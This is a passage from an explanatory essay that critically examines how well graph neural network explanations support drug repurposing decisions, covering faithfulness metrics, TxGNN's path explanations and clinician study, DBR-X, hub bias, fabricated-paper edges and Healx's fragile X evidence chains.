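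These experiments used models that classify whole graphs. The researchers argue that the problem applies directly to classifying nodes too, but they did not test models that predict links between drugs and diseases.

### What a passing score supports

A faithfulness score depends on which changes the tester makes to the graph. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved that an explanation can score very well under one set of changes and very badly under another, and found that the choice of changes can alter how models rank. On one artificial dataset, a model called LECI scored 81 and GSAT scored 78 when the tester could both delete edges and swap in parts of other graphs. When the tester could only delete edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI scored 82. These margins are small, but a bank or software supplier could choose whichever test made its product look better. Users cannot interpret a score without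 knowing which changes the tester made.

Some tests also favour explanations that are too long. Deleting an entire explanation has the same effect whether it contains two relevant edges or those two edges and fifty irrelevant ones. When Azzolin, Longa and colleagues enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30 percent of edges to the top 90 percent, the score on one common test rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the score on a version they had designed to penalise irrelevant edges fell from 54 to 34. They also proved that if a GNN can distinguish every neighbourhood from every other, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a node's label is everything within the model's reach, which is the same whatever the model has learned. Similarly, on the sentences in the 2026 experiments, GSAT returned the whole graph as its explanation, and EST rejected none of its answers.

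A low faithfulness score can also be misleading. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that the smallest subgraph sufficient for a prediction can have a faithfulness of zero. Its measure combines sufficiency (the prediction survives changes to everything else) with necessity (the prediction changes when the explanation does), and the result is zero if either is zero. For example, a drug may be connected to a disease through two proteins, with either route enough for the model to predict a treatment. The smallest explanation shows only one route. Removing it leaves the prediction unchanged because the other route remains, so necessity is zero. A laboratory scientist could still use the explanation to design a good experiment.

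Papers also use the same name for different properties. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (July 2026) presented a new method and reported its fidelity and stability on ten datasets. Stability there means that the fidelity score changes little as the explanation gets longer or shorter. In the 2022 audit, it meant that the explanation changes little when the input does. A police analyst who wants to know whether correcting one record would change an explanation needs the audit's measure, and could easily mistake a good score on the other measure for it.

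An average unfaithfulness of 0.02 may mean that every explanation is off by 0.02, or that 49 explanations out of 50 are perfect and one is off by 1.0, which is enough to reverse a confident prediction. A clinician looking at one drug for one patient cannot tell from the average how far off the explanation she sees is.

Developers can nonetheless give users good grounds for some confidence if they report what changes they tried and how much of the graph the explanations kept, and show that the method clearly beats random choice on the same model and that deliberately false explanations fail the test. Users could then reasonably believe that most explanations of predictions like those tested contain what the model needed. They would still have no grounds for believing that the predictions are correct, because neither faithfulness nor stability is calculated using the true outcome.

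## Clinicians judging TxGNN's drug predictions

TxGNN is a graph neural network that ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases, 92 percent of which have no approved drug. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) describe the model and a tool that explains each prediction with paths through a knowledge graph. They report that medical professionals judged predictions 46 percent more accurately with the paths than without them. Because some of those predictions were wrong, the experiment could in principle show whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes, which no faithfulness score can show.

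### How TxGNN ranks drugs for an untreated disease

TxGNN's knowledge graph has 123,527 nodes and about eight million edges. These include 9,388 indications, each linking a drug to a disease that it treats, and 30,675 contraindications, each linking a drug to a disease in which it would do harm. Message passing gives every drug and every disease a list of numbers. The model then calculates the likelihood of a relation $r$, such as "indication", between disease $i$ and drug $j$:

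$$p_{ijr} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\sum_k h_{ik}\, w_{rk}\, h_{jk}\big)}$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two lists, $w_r$ is a list of learned weights for the relation, and $k$ indexes the positions in the lists. The sum corresponds to the multiplication in the invented graph with drugs A and B, and the rest of the formula converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Sorting all 7,957 drugs by this number produces the ranking for a disease.

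A poorly studied disease has few neighbours, so message passing has little to work with. TxGNN therefore borrows from similar diseases. It measures similarity by the proteins, symptoms, exposures and related diseases that two diseases have in common. If the three most similar diseases share six, three and one of these neighbours with the disease in question, their lists enter an average with weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The model then mixes this average with the disease's own list. The borrowed share is

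$$c = 0.7\,e^{-0.7n} + 0.2$$

where $n$ is the number of neighbours that the disease has through the relation in question. For indications, that is the number of known treatments. The borrowed share is 22 percent for a disease with five known treatments, 55 percent for a disease with one and 90 percent for a disease with none.

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is calculated by sorting drug–disease pairs by score and working down the list. At each point, precision is the share of pairs so far that are true, and recall is the share of all true pairs found so far. The AUPRC is 1 if every true pair ranks above every false one. In a list of five pairs with the true ones in first and third place, precision is 1 at the first true pair and 2/3 at the second, which gives an AUPRC of about 0.83. A random order gives an AUPRC roughly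 equal to the share of true pairs in the list.

When the tested diseases had some known drugs in the training data, TxGNN scored 0.913, against 0.873 for the best of eight other methods. That task is fairly easy, because a model that has learned that an antidepressant treats depression can guess that it also treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the researchers hid every known drug for the tested diseases, TxGNN's lead over the next best method grew to 19.0 percent for indications and 23.9 percent for contraindications.

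The abstract of the 2024 paper reports larger gains, of 49.2 and 35.1 percent. An earlier preprint by Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2023), *Zero-shot prediction of therapeutic use with geometric deep learning and clinician centered design*, gives the same two percentages as the gain over a single older GNN. The smaller figures better show how far TxGNN is ahead of its competitors.

In a test closer to real use, also reported in the preprint, the researchers checked where TxGNN had ranked ten therapies that American regulators approved after the model's data ended. On average, the therapies were 30 percent of the way down the list, or around 2,400th place. Even faricimab, an eye drug and one of the best placed, came around 180th. Maribavir, an antiviral, was 66 percent of the way down, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to the graph's lack of data on how viruses interact with human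 cells. A clinician who knew about this gap could discount the model's rankings of antivirals. A path explanation would not reveal the gap, because such an explanation contains only edges that are in the graph.

### Edge scores and the faithfulness check

To explain its predictions, TxGNN uses GraphMask, which was the most faithful method on one dataset in Agarwal and colleagues' audit and the least faithful on another. GraphMask puts a gate on every edge in every round of message passing. A small neural network takes the messages of the two connected nodes and gives the edge a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the gate is open and the message $m$ goes through. Otherwise a learned stand-in $b$ replaces it:

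$$\hat m = z\,m + (1-z)\,b$$

where $z$ is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. Training adjusts the gates to make the following quantity small:

$$\text{number of open gates} + \lambda\big((\hat p - p)^2 - \beta\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original prediction, $\hat p$ is the prediction with the gates in place, and $\beta$ is the change the researchers will tolerate. Closing gates reduces the first term. If the predictions change by more than $\beta$ allows, the training procedure raises $\lambda$, which increases the penalty on further changes. With $\beta$ at 0.001, for example, a prediction could fall from 0.89 to 0.87, since the squared difference is 0.0004, but a fall to 0.79 would exceed the limit. All gates start open because, if they started at random, the first masked predictions would be so far off that training would concentrate on correcting them.

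The tool then joins the high-scoring edges into paths between the drug and the disease. Users can raise the threshold to see fewer paths.

Huang and colleagues checked faithfulness by comparing the model's AUPRC on different sets of edges. It was 0.890 on the full graph, 0.886 with only the edges that scored above 0.5 (14.9 percent of the total), and 0.628 with only the other 85.1 percent.

The fall to 0.628 is the more informative result. Random selections of edges often did well in the audit, so keeping most of the accuracy with a small selection proves little unless a random selection of the same size does worse. A random 85 percent of the edges would probably have preserved most of the model's accuracy, so the poor result from the 85 percent that GraphMask rejected suggests that it had found edges the model needed.

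This supports GraphMask's selection as a whole, but a clinician sees only a few short paths. If the 14.9 percent refers to the complete graph, the selection contains about 1.2 million edges. The paths on screen may account for only part of a score, as the path in the invented graph did. AUPRC also measures the ranking of many pairs together, so it can stay almost the same while some individual predictions change.

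The model takes 90 percent of an untreated disease's representation from similar diseases, which Huang and colleagues describe as equivalent to adding new edges between them. The knowledge graph does not contain these edges, so the paths, which use only the graph's own edges, also cannot show which diseases the model drew on or how much each contributed. A clinician might well want to know that a suggestion for one rare disease came mostly from its resemblance to another.

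### Why the designers chose paths

The interface began as DrugExplorer, a tool that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) present in *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI* ("XAI" means explainable AI). They designed it for biologists, physicians and pharmacologists who have a long list of predicted drugs and can investigate only a few.

The designers started from the way such experts explain drugs to one another. For example, ibuprofen relieves pain because it inhibits COX, an enzyme in the arachidonic acid pathway that the body needs to make prostaglandins, which are important mediators of pain. In a knowledge graph, this explanation becomes a path from ibuprofen to COX, then to the arachidonic acid pathway, then to pain. Wang and colleagues judged a list of important neighbouring nodes to be the least like this reasoning. A subgraph might contain a sensible path, but the reader would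 have to find it among many other edges.

They therefore chose the format for its plausibility and the algorithm, GraphMask, for its faithfulness. Separating the two decisions is reasonable, since a faithful explanation is useless if nobody can read it. However, a path looks like a pharmacological argument even when it lacks an essential part of one. The ibuprofen path omits the word "inhibits", so a drug that stimulated COX and made the pain worse could have the same path.

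In one such case, from their own demonstration, Wang and colleagues asked the tool for drugs against Alzheimer's disease. One group of suggestions included pergolide and orphenadrine, which doctors use for Parkinson's disease. The paths linked the drugs' target proteins to proteins associated with Alzheimer's. But Wang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that some drugs in this group may be unsuitable for people with Alzheimer's. The model may have found a real connection, but the paths did not show whether it was a reason to prescribe the drugs or to avoid them.

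The interface groups paths by type, such as drug–protein–pathway–disease, and lets users hide any type they find unconvincing. This makes a crowded screen easier to read but changes only the display. If a prediction depends mainly on the hidden paths, the user sees only the more persuasive paths, even though they contributed less to the prediction.

### One experiment in two papers

Wang and colleagues tested the formats with 12 medical professionals. Five were practising physicians, five clinical researchers, and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each assessed 16 drug–disease pairs that the model had predicted as treatments. Twelve of the predictions were right and four were wrong. For every pair, participants decided whether the drug could be used for the disease and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

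Each participant assessed four pairs in each of four conditions. In one condition, participants saw only the model's confidence score, and in the others they also saw paths, a subgraph or a list of neighbouring nodes. GraphMask generated all the explanations, so the study compared ways of presenting its output. The researchers varied the order of pairs and conditions between participants.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) | Seconds per prediction |
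|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 0.792 | 3.54 | 58 |
| Subgraph | 0.667 | 3.17 | 92 |
| Neighbouring nodes | 0.542 | 2.69 | 93 |
| Score only | 0.542 | 2.38 | 18 |

Participants were significantly more accurate and more confident when shown paths than when shown nodes or the score alone. They were also significantly faster with paths than with subgraphs, but the differences in accuracy and confidence between those two were not statistically significant. Participants took five times as long with the list of nodes as with the score alone and were no more accurate, so adding an explanation was not enough to improve decisions.

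The 2024 paper presents these results as an evaluation of TxGNN. Its figures for paths and for the score alone match the earlier paper's to three decimal places. Both papers also report the same number of men and women, the same average age, and the same 12 right and four wrong predictions. The session length of 65 minutes in the later paper equals the 40 minutes of assessment plus 25 minutes of interview in the earlier one. The two papers almost certainly describe one experiment, not an original study and a replication.

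Huang and colleagues report 192 trials across all four conditions (12 participants times 16 predictions). The comparison between paths and the score alone involves 48 trials on each side. Accuracy was 0.792 with paths (38 of 48 correct) and 0.542 with the score alone (26 of 48). The reported improvement of 46 percent is therefore a difference of 12 answers, or 25 percentage points, with a P value of 0.044, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

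The participants may also have been judging predictions from an earlier model than the published TxGNN. Wang and colleagues describe a graph with more than 22,000 diseases and 32 types of relation, while the graph in the 2024 paper has 17,080 diseases and 29 types of relation. They also do not mention the step that borrows from similar diseases. This possibility matters little for the comparison between formats, but it weakens the experiment as evidence about explanations of TxGNN's predictions for untreated diseases.

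### More agreement or better judgement

In the 2023 preprint, Huang and colleagues argued that participants had become better at distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones, since the experiment included both and accuracy had gone up. But someone who accepted all 16 predictions, as Ruth did with her ten, would score 0.75 without telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

If each condition had the same mix of predictions as the whole experiment, its 48 trials included 36 right predictions and 12 wrong ones, so accepting every prediction would have produced 36 correct answers. Participants gave 26 correct answers with the score alone, ten fewer than this, and 38 with paths, two more. Ten of the 12 additional correct answers could therefore have come from participants being more willing to agree with the model.

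The table below shows two ways participants could have reached 38. The totals come from the experiment, and the breakdowns are invented.

| | Right predictions accepted (of 36) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 12) | Correct answers (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Paths, if they mainly increased agreement | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Paths, if they improved judgement | 28 | 10 | 38 |

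Participants should have caught more wrong predictions with explanations than without if the paths improved their judgement, and fewer if the paths mainly made them more likely to agree. Agreement alone cannot explain the whole result, because at least two of the 38 correct answers must have been rejections of wrong predictions. But catching only two of the 12 wrong predictions would be a poor result for explanations meant to improve judgement.

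As with Ruth and Karim, the difference would be obvious if only a quarter of the predictions were right. At the rates in the table, participants who had mainly become more willing to agree with the model would then decide correctly in about 38 percent of cases, and those whose judgement had improved would do so in about 82 percent. In real use, the share of correct predictions may well be closer to a quarter than to three-quarters, because a model that ranks thousands of drugs for an untreated disease is likely to place many ineffective ones near the top.

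Deciding between these possibilities requires the participants' accuracy on the four wrong predictions in each condition, which neither paper gives in its main text. Huang and colleagues report that participants were more confident in correct predictions when they had explanations. Without the same figure for wrong predictions, we cannot tell whether participants recognised good predictions or became more confident in all of them. In the questionnaire, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable, but this reflects their trust in the tool and does not show whether they relied on it appropriately. The 2024 paper nevertheless concludes that paths helped experts find where predictions fail.

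A breakdown would give only a rough answer because there were few wrong predictions. If participants had rejected nine of the 12 wrong ones in the path condition, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true rejection rate would run from about 47 to 91 percent. This calculation treats the 12 trials as independent, although they concern only four drug–disease pairs. Using equal numbers of right and wrong predictions would double the number of trials with wrong predictions and reduce the score a participant would get by accepting every prediction to 0.5.

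The gain may still have been useful even if it came mostly from participants agreeing with the model more often, because those who saw only a score were too sceptical of a model that was right three times out of four. Overcoming this scepticism would have some value in an early laboratory screen, but much less for a prescriber.

### How the experts described their reasoning

Wang and colleagues report seeing no blind trust in the explanations. All 12 participants said they first considered what they already knew about the drug and the disease. When this was enough to decide, nine still read the explanation to check their decision and assess the explanation itself. The time they spent supports this account, since people who trust an explanation blindly do not usually study it for a minute.

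However, these are the participants' own descriptions, and they are most reassuring for the predictions on which participants needed the least help. When participants did not know the drug or the disease, they judged whether the explanation made medical sense. Five said that a path from the disease through one protein to the drug was strong evidence. One clinical researcher was less convinced by paths through a part of the body where two proteins both occur, calling them "more like a correlation rather than a causation". This reasoning is careful, but a wrong prediction can also have a path through one protein, and the same reasoning would then favor accepting it.

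Two participants searched the lists of neighbouring nodes for any that appeared near both the drug and the disease, in effect trying to rebuild a path by hand, and one of the 12 found this "extremely painful". Others used the lists as background information. A physician checked whether the symptoms and pathways near the drug were related to the disease, and filled in the connection from memory. Wang and colleagues conclude that experts reshape an explanation that does not suit how they think.

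Reshaping shows that the participants were active, but the reason they arrived at was partly their own. If a physician supplies the missing link between a drug and a disease, that link may be medically correct yet have played no part in the model's prediction. The physician may then take the agreement between the model and medical knowledge as confirmation, even though the physician supplied all of that knowledge. Participants seem to have sensed this problem, since they reported low confidence with the lists.

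Their opinions also changed with use. During the tutorial, one researcher thought the subgraph was far better than the other formats. After assessing the 16 predictions, the same researcher preferred paths because they gave the same information more directly, and said the subgraph was just more attractive.

Three participants said that thick lines in the displays, which marked edges important to the model's prediction, were easy to misread as strong biological effects. Five wanted more biomedical detail about the nodes and edges, such as how a protein is involved in a pathway.

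One pain specialist who often prescribed drugs for unapproved uses said he would pick suggestions from the tool that had medically meaningful explanations, verify the mechanism and check for adverse effects. He would then prescribe the drug to some patients who had not responded to the standard treatment. A clinical trial would follow only if the drug seemed to work. Other participants stressed that trials were essential, but this specialist would use the explanation to help decide who received a drug before anyone had tested it for that use.

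### Zolpidem for Kleefstra syndrome

Huang and colleagues also examined predictions for three rare diseases in detail. The most surprising was for Kleefstra syndrome, a genetic condition that delays speech and often involves autism and weak muscle tone. TxGNN ranked zolpidem, a sleeping pill, first with a score of 0.917. A sedative seems a strange choice for a child whose brain is underdeveloped.

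One of the paths runs from Kleefstra syndrome to EHMT1, the gene whose mutations cause it, then to the prefrontal cortex, then to a gene for part of the receptor that zolpidem acts on, and finally to zolpidem. Another goes through intellectual disability and a form of autism to the same receptor. Huang and colleagues interpret these paths as a sign that zolpidem might reduce susceptibility to autism and improve how the prefrontal cortex works.

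The two edges that meet at the prefrontal cortex record only that both genes are active there. The clinical researcher in the user study compared this type of path to a correlation. None of the edges indicates that zolpidem would improve anything, so the idea of a benefit came from the people reading the path.

They then looked for medical evidence and found that zolpidem sometimes has the opposite of its usual effect. In some people with severe brain injuries or neurodevelopmental disorders, it has temporarily improved speech, movement and alertness. Huang and colleagues say this is supported by anecdotal evidence and some clinical studies, and that these cases were not in the model's training data.

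The path was useful here because it prompted specialists to look more closely at a drug they would probably have dismissed, and they found a line of research that might be worth pursuing. But the case is a weak test of the explanation. If the literature had shown that sedatives make Kleefstra syndrome worse, the same path connecting the drug, its receptor and the cortex would have explained that equally well.

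In the other two cases, the paths also agreed with the literature, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many surprising predictions they found no support for. In one of these cases, TxGNN predicted that tretinoin, an acne drug, could treat Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder. Part of the explanation was a link through albumin, the protein that carries tretinoin in the blood. Albumin also carries many other drugs, so this link does little to distinguish tretinoin from them. A reader who searches for evidence for a path will often find some. In a fairer test, specialists would evaluate paths for drugs known to fail alongside paths for promising ones.

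### Comparison with off-label prescriptions

For a larger check, the researchers compared TxGNN's predictions with off-label prescribing, in which doctors use a drug for a condition that regulators haven't approved it to treat. If doctors already tend to give a drug to patients with a certain disease, they may have found that it helps. The researchers analysed the records of 1,272,085 adults in the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, covering 478 diseases and 1,290 drugs.

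The measure was the logarithm of an odds ratio. If 20 of 100 patients with a disease take a drug, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 100 of 10,100 other patients take it, the odds are 100 to 10,000, or 0.01. The odds ratio is 25, and its natural logarithm is about 3.2. A value of 0 would mean that patients with the disease and other patients were equally likely to take the drug.

For each disease, Huang and colleagues removed the drugs that the graph already linked to it and examined TxGNN's highest-ranked remaining suggestion. These top suggestions had an average log odds ratio of 2.26, compared with about 1.09 for the bottom half of the ranking and 2.92 for approved treatments. The paper describes the average for the top suggestions as 107 percent higher than that for the bottom half. Percentages of logarithms are hard to interpret, but if the logarithms are natural, the corresponding odds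 ratios are about 9.6 for the top suggestions, 3.0 for the bottom half and 18.5 for approved treatments.

The drugs TxGNN ranks highest therefore resemble what doctors prescribe, at least on average, but this does not establish that the drugs work. Patients often have several conditions, and the analysis counts any drug and disease that occur in the same patient, even if the drug was prescribed for something else. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding, along with bias in who appears in the records, limits their conclusions. They found no similar increase for contraindicated drugs, which makes it less likely that side effects explain the result. The model's predictions may also match doctors' prescriptions because both are based on the same published research, in which case they could share its mistakes.

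The records also provide little evidence about the diseases TxGNN was built for, because a drug can score well only if doctors already give it to patients with the disease. A newly proposed drug for an untreated disease would not appear in them. The comparison uses only the ranking, so the same model without explanations would have received the same result.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily a reader can accept a supporting reason that does not quite fit. TxGNN's top suggestion for Wilson's disease was deferasirox, with a high log odds ratio of 5.26. Huang and colleagues add that, according to the literature, the drug may effectively remove iron from the liver. But Wilson's disease causes copper to build up in the body, so a clinician would still need to ask whether deferasirox removes copper.

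## Drug rationales checked against known mechanisms, experiments and trials

Readers can often find some support for a path, so researchers who want to know whether convincing paths lead to drugs that work need evidence they did not choose to fit the path. The easiest evidence to get is a database of mechanisms that curators recorded without reference to the model's predictions. Laboratory experiments are a stricter test because they may show that the drug does not do what the path implies. Only trials in patients can show directly whether the drug helps them.

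### DBR-X and the mechanisms of known drugs

DrugMechDB is a database of how drugs work. Its curators turned descriptions in DrugBank, Wikipedia and research papers into small graphs for 4,664 drug–disease pairs, according to *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025). Each graph begins at the drug and ends at the disease.

*A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning* (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of DBR-X against DrugMechDB. DBR-X is a GNN that predicts new uses for drugs and explains its predictions with paths. Gonzalez-Cavazos was also the first author of the paper that introduced DrugMechDB.

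DBR-X works from similar cases, first retrieving the 15 drugs most similar to the one in question. It compares drugs by the cosine similarity of their profiles, which use ones and zeros to record which types of edge each drug has. With four edge types, for example, the profiles (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) have a similarity of 2/3. The comparison is coarse because two drugs that act on unrelated proteins can have identical profiles. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues list this among the model's limitations.

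The model then identifies the kinds of chain that link the similar drugs to the diseases they treat, such as drug–gene–pathway–disease, and collects every chain of the same kinds that starts from the new drug. A GNN runs on the resulting small graph and ranks diseases by how closely they resemble those that the 15 drugs treat.

In tests on approved uses, DBR-X ranked the right disease first 28 percent of the time and in the top ten 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 and 56 percent for the best competing model. The right disease was therefore missing from DBR-X's top ten in 43 percent of cases. A clear path to a highly ranked disease may well explain a wrong prediction.

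To produce the paths, DBR-X learns a mask that gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1. Training makes the following sum small:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + L_{\text{path}}$$

The first term grows when masking changes the model's representation of the disease, so it rewards faithfulness. The second term favours edges that form good paths from drug to disease, judged partly by whether the nodes on a path have a moderate number of connections. This builds in the researchers' view of what a mechanism should look like.

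For the comparison with DrugMechDB, the researchers counted an edge as correct if it appeared in the curated mechanism and as wrong otherwise. They scored each method by ROC-AUC, the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong edge in which the correct edge has the higher weight. Suppose four edges have weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the curated mechanism contains those with 0.9 and 0.6. The 0.9 edge has a higher weight than both wrong edges, and the 0.6 edge has a higher weight than only one, so the correct edge ranks higher in three of the four pairs and the score is 0.75. Random weights would score 0.5 on average.

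DBR-X had a higher ROC-AUC than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PaGE-Link, which also explains by paths. All four worked on the same kind of small graph. DBR-X's highest-weighted edges included nearly twice as many curated edges as those of the other methods. It eventually recovered all the curated edges, while the others levelled off at 35 to 40 percent.

The ROC-AUC comparison used only 20 samples, as did the test of how strongly to prefer moderately connected nodes. If the researchers chose the final setting using the same samples on which they compared the methods, DBR-X had an advantage over the others. They credit this preference, which rewards plausible paths, for much of DBR-X's better match with DrugMechDB. The match is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. In a separate test of faithfulness, removing DBR-X's top edges quickly changed the model's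 representation of the disease, though PaGE-Link did almost as well.

Agreement with known mechanisms is some evidence that the method can find a mechanism when the graph contains one, but much weaker evidence about new uses. The curators and the builders of biomedical graphs draw on the same published research, which covers approved uses of a drug far better than untried ones. The scoring also counts every edge outside the curated mechanism as an error, so a method that found a real second mechanism would lose points for it.

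A path can also describe a drug's action correctly even if the drug fails in the new disease. DBR-X ranked bitolterol, an asthma drug, fourth for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that wastes the muscles. The path goes through the β2-adrenergic receptor, which bitolterol stimulates, and then through clathrin-mediated endocytosis, by which cells take in material from their surface. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues cite research in which drugs of this kind increased muscle mass. But endocytosis also removes the receptors from the cell surface, so the same path could explain why the drug might stop working.

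Readers must infer even more from their prediction for Timothy syndrome, a rare heart disorder. Mutations in the gene for one calcium channel cause the disease, but the path from the suggested drug, aranidipine, goes through a different calcium channel. The researchers propose that blocking this second channel might help prevent a failure of electrical conduction in the heart. As with zolpidem, the path does not show whether the effect would be helpful or harmful.

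### Well-connected nodes and false papers

DBR-X prefers moderately connected nodes because of hub bias. A hub is a node with far more edges than most, and a model that favours hubs can give a drug a high score largely because of how many connections it has. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a biomedical graph in which the average node connects to 31 others and the most connected node to 2,299. Some hubs have many edges because they matter in many diseases, and others because researchers have studied them for decades or because they stand for something as broad as "cancer".

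In an invented example, a graph contains 10,000 proteins, 500 of which are linked to disease D. A model scores each drug by counting the proteins linked to both the drug and the disease. If a drug's links were random, on average 5 percent of them would lead to proteins linked to the disease.

| Drug | Linked proteins | Shared with disease D | Expected by chance | Shared ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
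| E, heavily studied | 200 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| F, little studied | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| G, little studied | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |

The model ranks drug E first, although E shares no more proteins with the disease than expected by chance. Drug F, which ranks second, shares eight times as many as expected by chance.

If a clinician asks why E came first, an explanation method can offer ten drug–protein–disease paths. Every edge in them may be correct, and the paths are faithful because deleting any one of them lowers the score. But a random set of 200 proteins would also have supplied about ten such paths, and the clinician cannot learn this from any single path. Showing the number of the drug's connections beside the explanation would help more than adding another path.

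Message passing in real models can have an effect similar to counting, though they do more than count, because a node with more active neighbours can end up with larger values. Adjusting for the number of neighbours, as Decagon does, reduces the problem, but the learned weights may still depend on that number.

Later methods try to steer explanations away from hubs. AIhub's *rewarding explainability in drug repurposing with knowledge graphs* (2025) presents REx, which trains an agent to walk through a graph from drug to disease and rewards it for passing through specific concepts, such as "VEGF signaling pathway", instead of broad ones. REx's developers call a path faithful if it connects the drug to the disease, which is a much weaker requirement than matching what a separate model used to make its prediction.

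Explanation methods that avoid hubs (nodes with many connections) are more informative about biology, but they can also hide a model's bias toward hubs. If a drug scores highly because it has many connections, such a method will find a more specific path and make a poor prediction look better. A laboratory scientist looking for ideas for experiments might prefer that path, but someone deciding whether to trust the ranking needs to see the hubs.

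False papers can also shift a graph's rankings if software extracts edges from the literature and accepts the papers' claims. If a false paper claimed that drug G acts on two more of the disease's proteins, G would share five proteins out of 12 and overtake F on the simple count. Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021) report in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* that software had extracted nearly 20 percent of the relationships in their company's knowledge graph from the literature.

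Correcting for hubs does not help here. With the two false edges, G has 12 links and would share 0.6 proteins by chance, so its ratio rises from 6 to 8.3, above F's 8. The same edges would raise E's ratio only from 1 to about 1.2. The correction reduces the bias towards heavily studied drugs but makes little-studied ones, which often interest repurposing researchers most, easier to promote with false evidence. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues avoid both hubs and very sparsely connected nodes, partly because the sparse nodes may reflect noise.

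In another test, adding random edges to the graph changed DBR-X's edge weights less than PaGE-Link's. The correlation between the original and new weights was about 0.85 for DBR-X and about 0.75 for PaGE-Link. This is reassuring about accidental errors in a database. But a person who fabricates a paper to promote a drug would choose edges that connect it to the disease, and readers couldn't tell the resulting path from any other unless they could open the paper behind each edge.

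### Evidence chains for fragile X syndrome

Fragile X syndrome is a rare genetic disorder that affects cognition and behaviour. In *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological evidence generation in drug discovery* (2024), Sudhahar, Ozer and colleagues at the company Healx compared paths for two possible treatments with changes in the brains of treated mice. They call these paths evidence chains.

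Sulindac and ibudilast had ranked highly in several models that did not use a knowledge graph and could not produce biological explanations for their predictions. Both drugs had also already improved behaviour and cognition in mice with a disabled fragile X gene. Sudhahar and colleagues then used a different model, AnyBURL, to generate chains connecting each drug to the disease. These chains may be a good argument for the drugs, but they cannot faithfully explain why the first models selected them.

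AnyBURL, a graph model that is not a GNN, learns rules from paths in a knowledge graph. One rule is that a compound may treat a disease if it binds to a gene that a second compound activates, and the second compound is in a trial for that disease. A rule's confidence is the share of its matches in which the conclusion is true, so a rule with 200 matches, 50 of them known treatments, has a confidence of 0.25. AnyBURL ranks each drug by the highest-confidence rule that supports it.

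Each rule can match a great many paths, so Sudhahar and colleagues built filters to reduce the number. The filters discard rules that rely too heavily on disease categories or on unproven treatments. One discarded kind of path linked tobramycin, an antibiotic, to cystic fibrosis through cataract and the category "rare genetic disease". If two paths differ only in whether a drug treats a disease or is in a trial for it, the filters keep the one in which the drug treats the disease. Finally, they keep only paths that contain at least one gene or biological pathway from a list that curators compiled for the disease.

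The researchers measured the reduction on two diseases with approved treatments:

| | Parkinson's disease | Cystic fibrosis |
|---|---|---|
| All short paths from the approved drugs | 719,203 | 310,901 |
| Paths that matched AnyBURL's rules | 156,254 | 112,276 |
| Paths left after filtering | 34,738 | 44,025 |
| Total reduction | 95% | 85% |

For cystic fibrosis, the filters still left an average of about 2,600 chains for each of 17 drugs, more than any expert is likely to read. Fragile X has no approved treatment and so has fewer connections in the graph, which left fewer chains after filtering, 249 for sulindac and 324 for ibudilast. Sudhahar and colleagues consider this few enough for experts to review.

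The filters also changed the kind of reasons the experts saw. High-confidence rules were often based on little more than the drug treating a related disease. Rules that involved genes and pathways had lower confidence but made better biological sense. The last filter, as the paper describes it, removes any chain with no gene or pathway. AnyBURL ranks a drug by its most confident rule, so this filter can remove the reason for the drug's rank. Hiding unconvincing types of path in TxGNN's interface can have a similar effect. For a scientist planning an experiment, explanations that make better biological sense may be worth that loss.

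Experts reviewed chains and picked out significant ones for the two fragile X drugs, but they did not rate a random sample, so we don't know how many of the 573 chains were sound. In a separate check on the other two diseases, drug discovery scientists marked the rules that they thought could yield relevant chains. The filters kept all of these rules, but a filter that removed nothing would also have passed this check. The paper also points out that the chains contained the most relevant genes and pathways, but this is expected because the last filter required at least one from the curators' list.

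The mouse experiments could in principle have contradicted the chains. Mice received injections for two weeks, and the researchers then measured gene activity in their brains. For ibudilast, the paper lists six genes from the chains:

| Gene | Change after ibudilast | P value |
|---|---|---|
| PDE4D | up | 0.028 |
| PENK | down | 0.043 |
| FOS | up | 0.060 |
| AKT1 | down | 0.029 |
| MEF2C | up | 0.029 |
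| NPY2R | down | 0.009 |

For sulindac, it lists lower activity in three genes, PTGS1, PTGS2 and MAPK3, with P values between 0.003 and 0.027. The chains had linked sulindac to fragile X through all three.

Sudhahar and colleagues describe a strong correlation between the chains and the experiments, but their tables list only genes that both appeared in the chains and responded to the drugs. To judge the match, a reader would need to know how many genes in the chains did not respond. Ibudilast changed the activity of 1,335 genes and sulindac changed 3,215. If the experiment measured 15,000 genes, sulindac altered about a fifth of them, and 14 genes chosen at random would include about three that changed.

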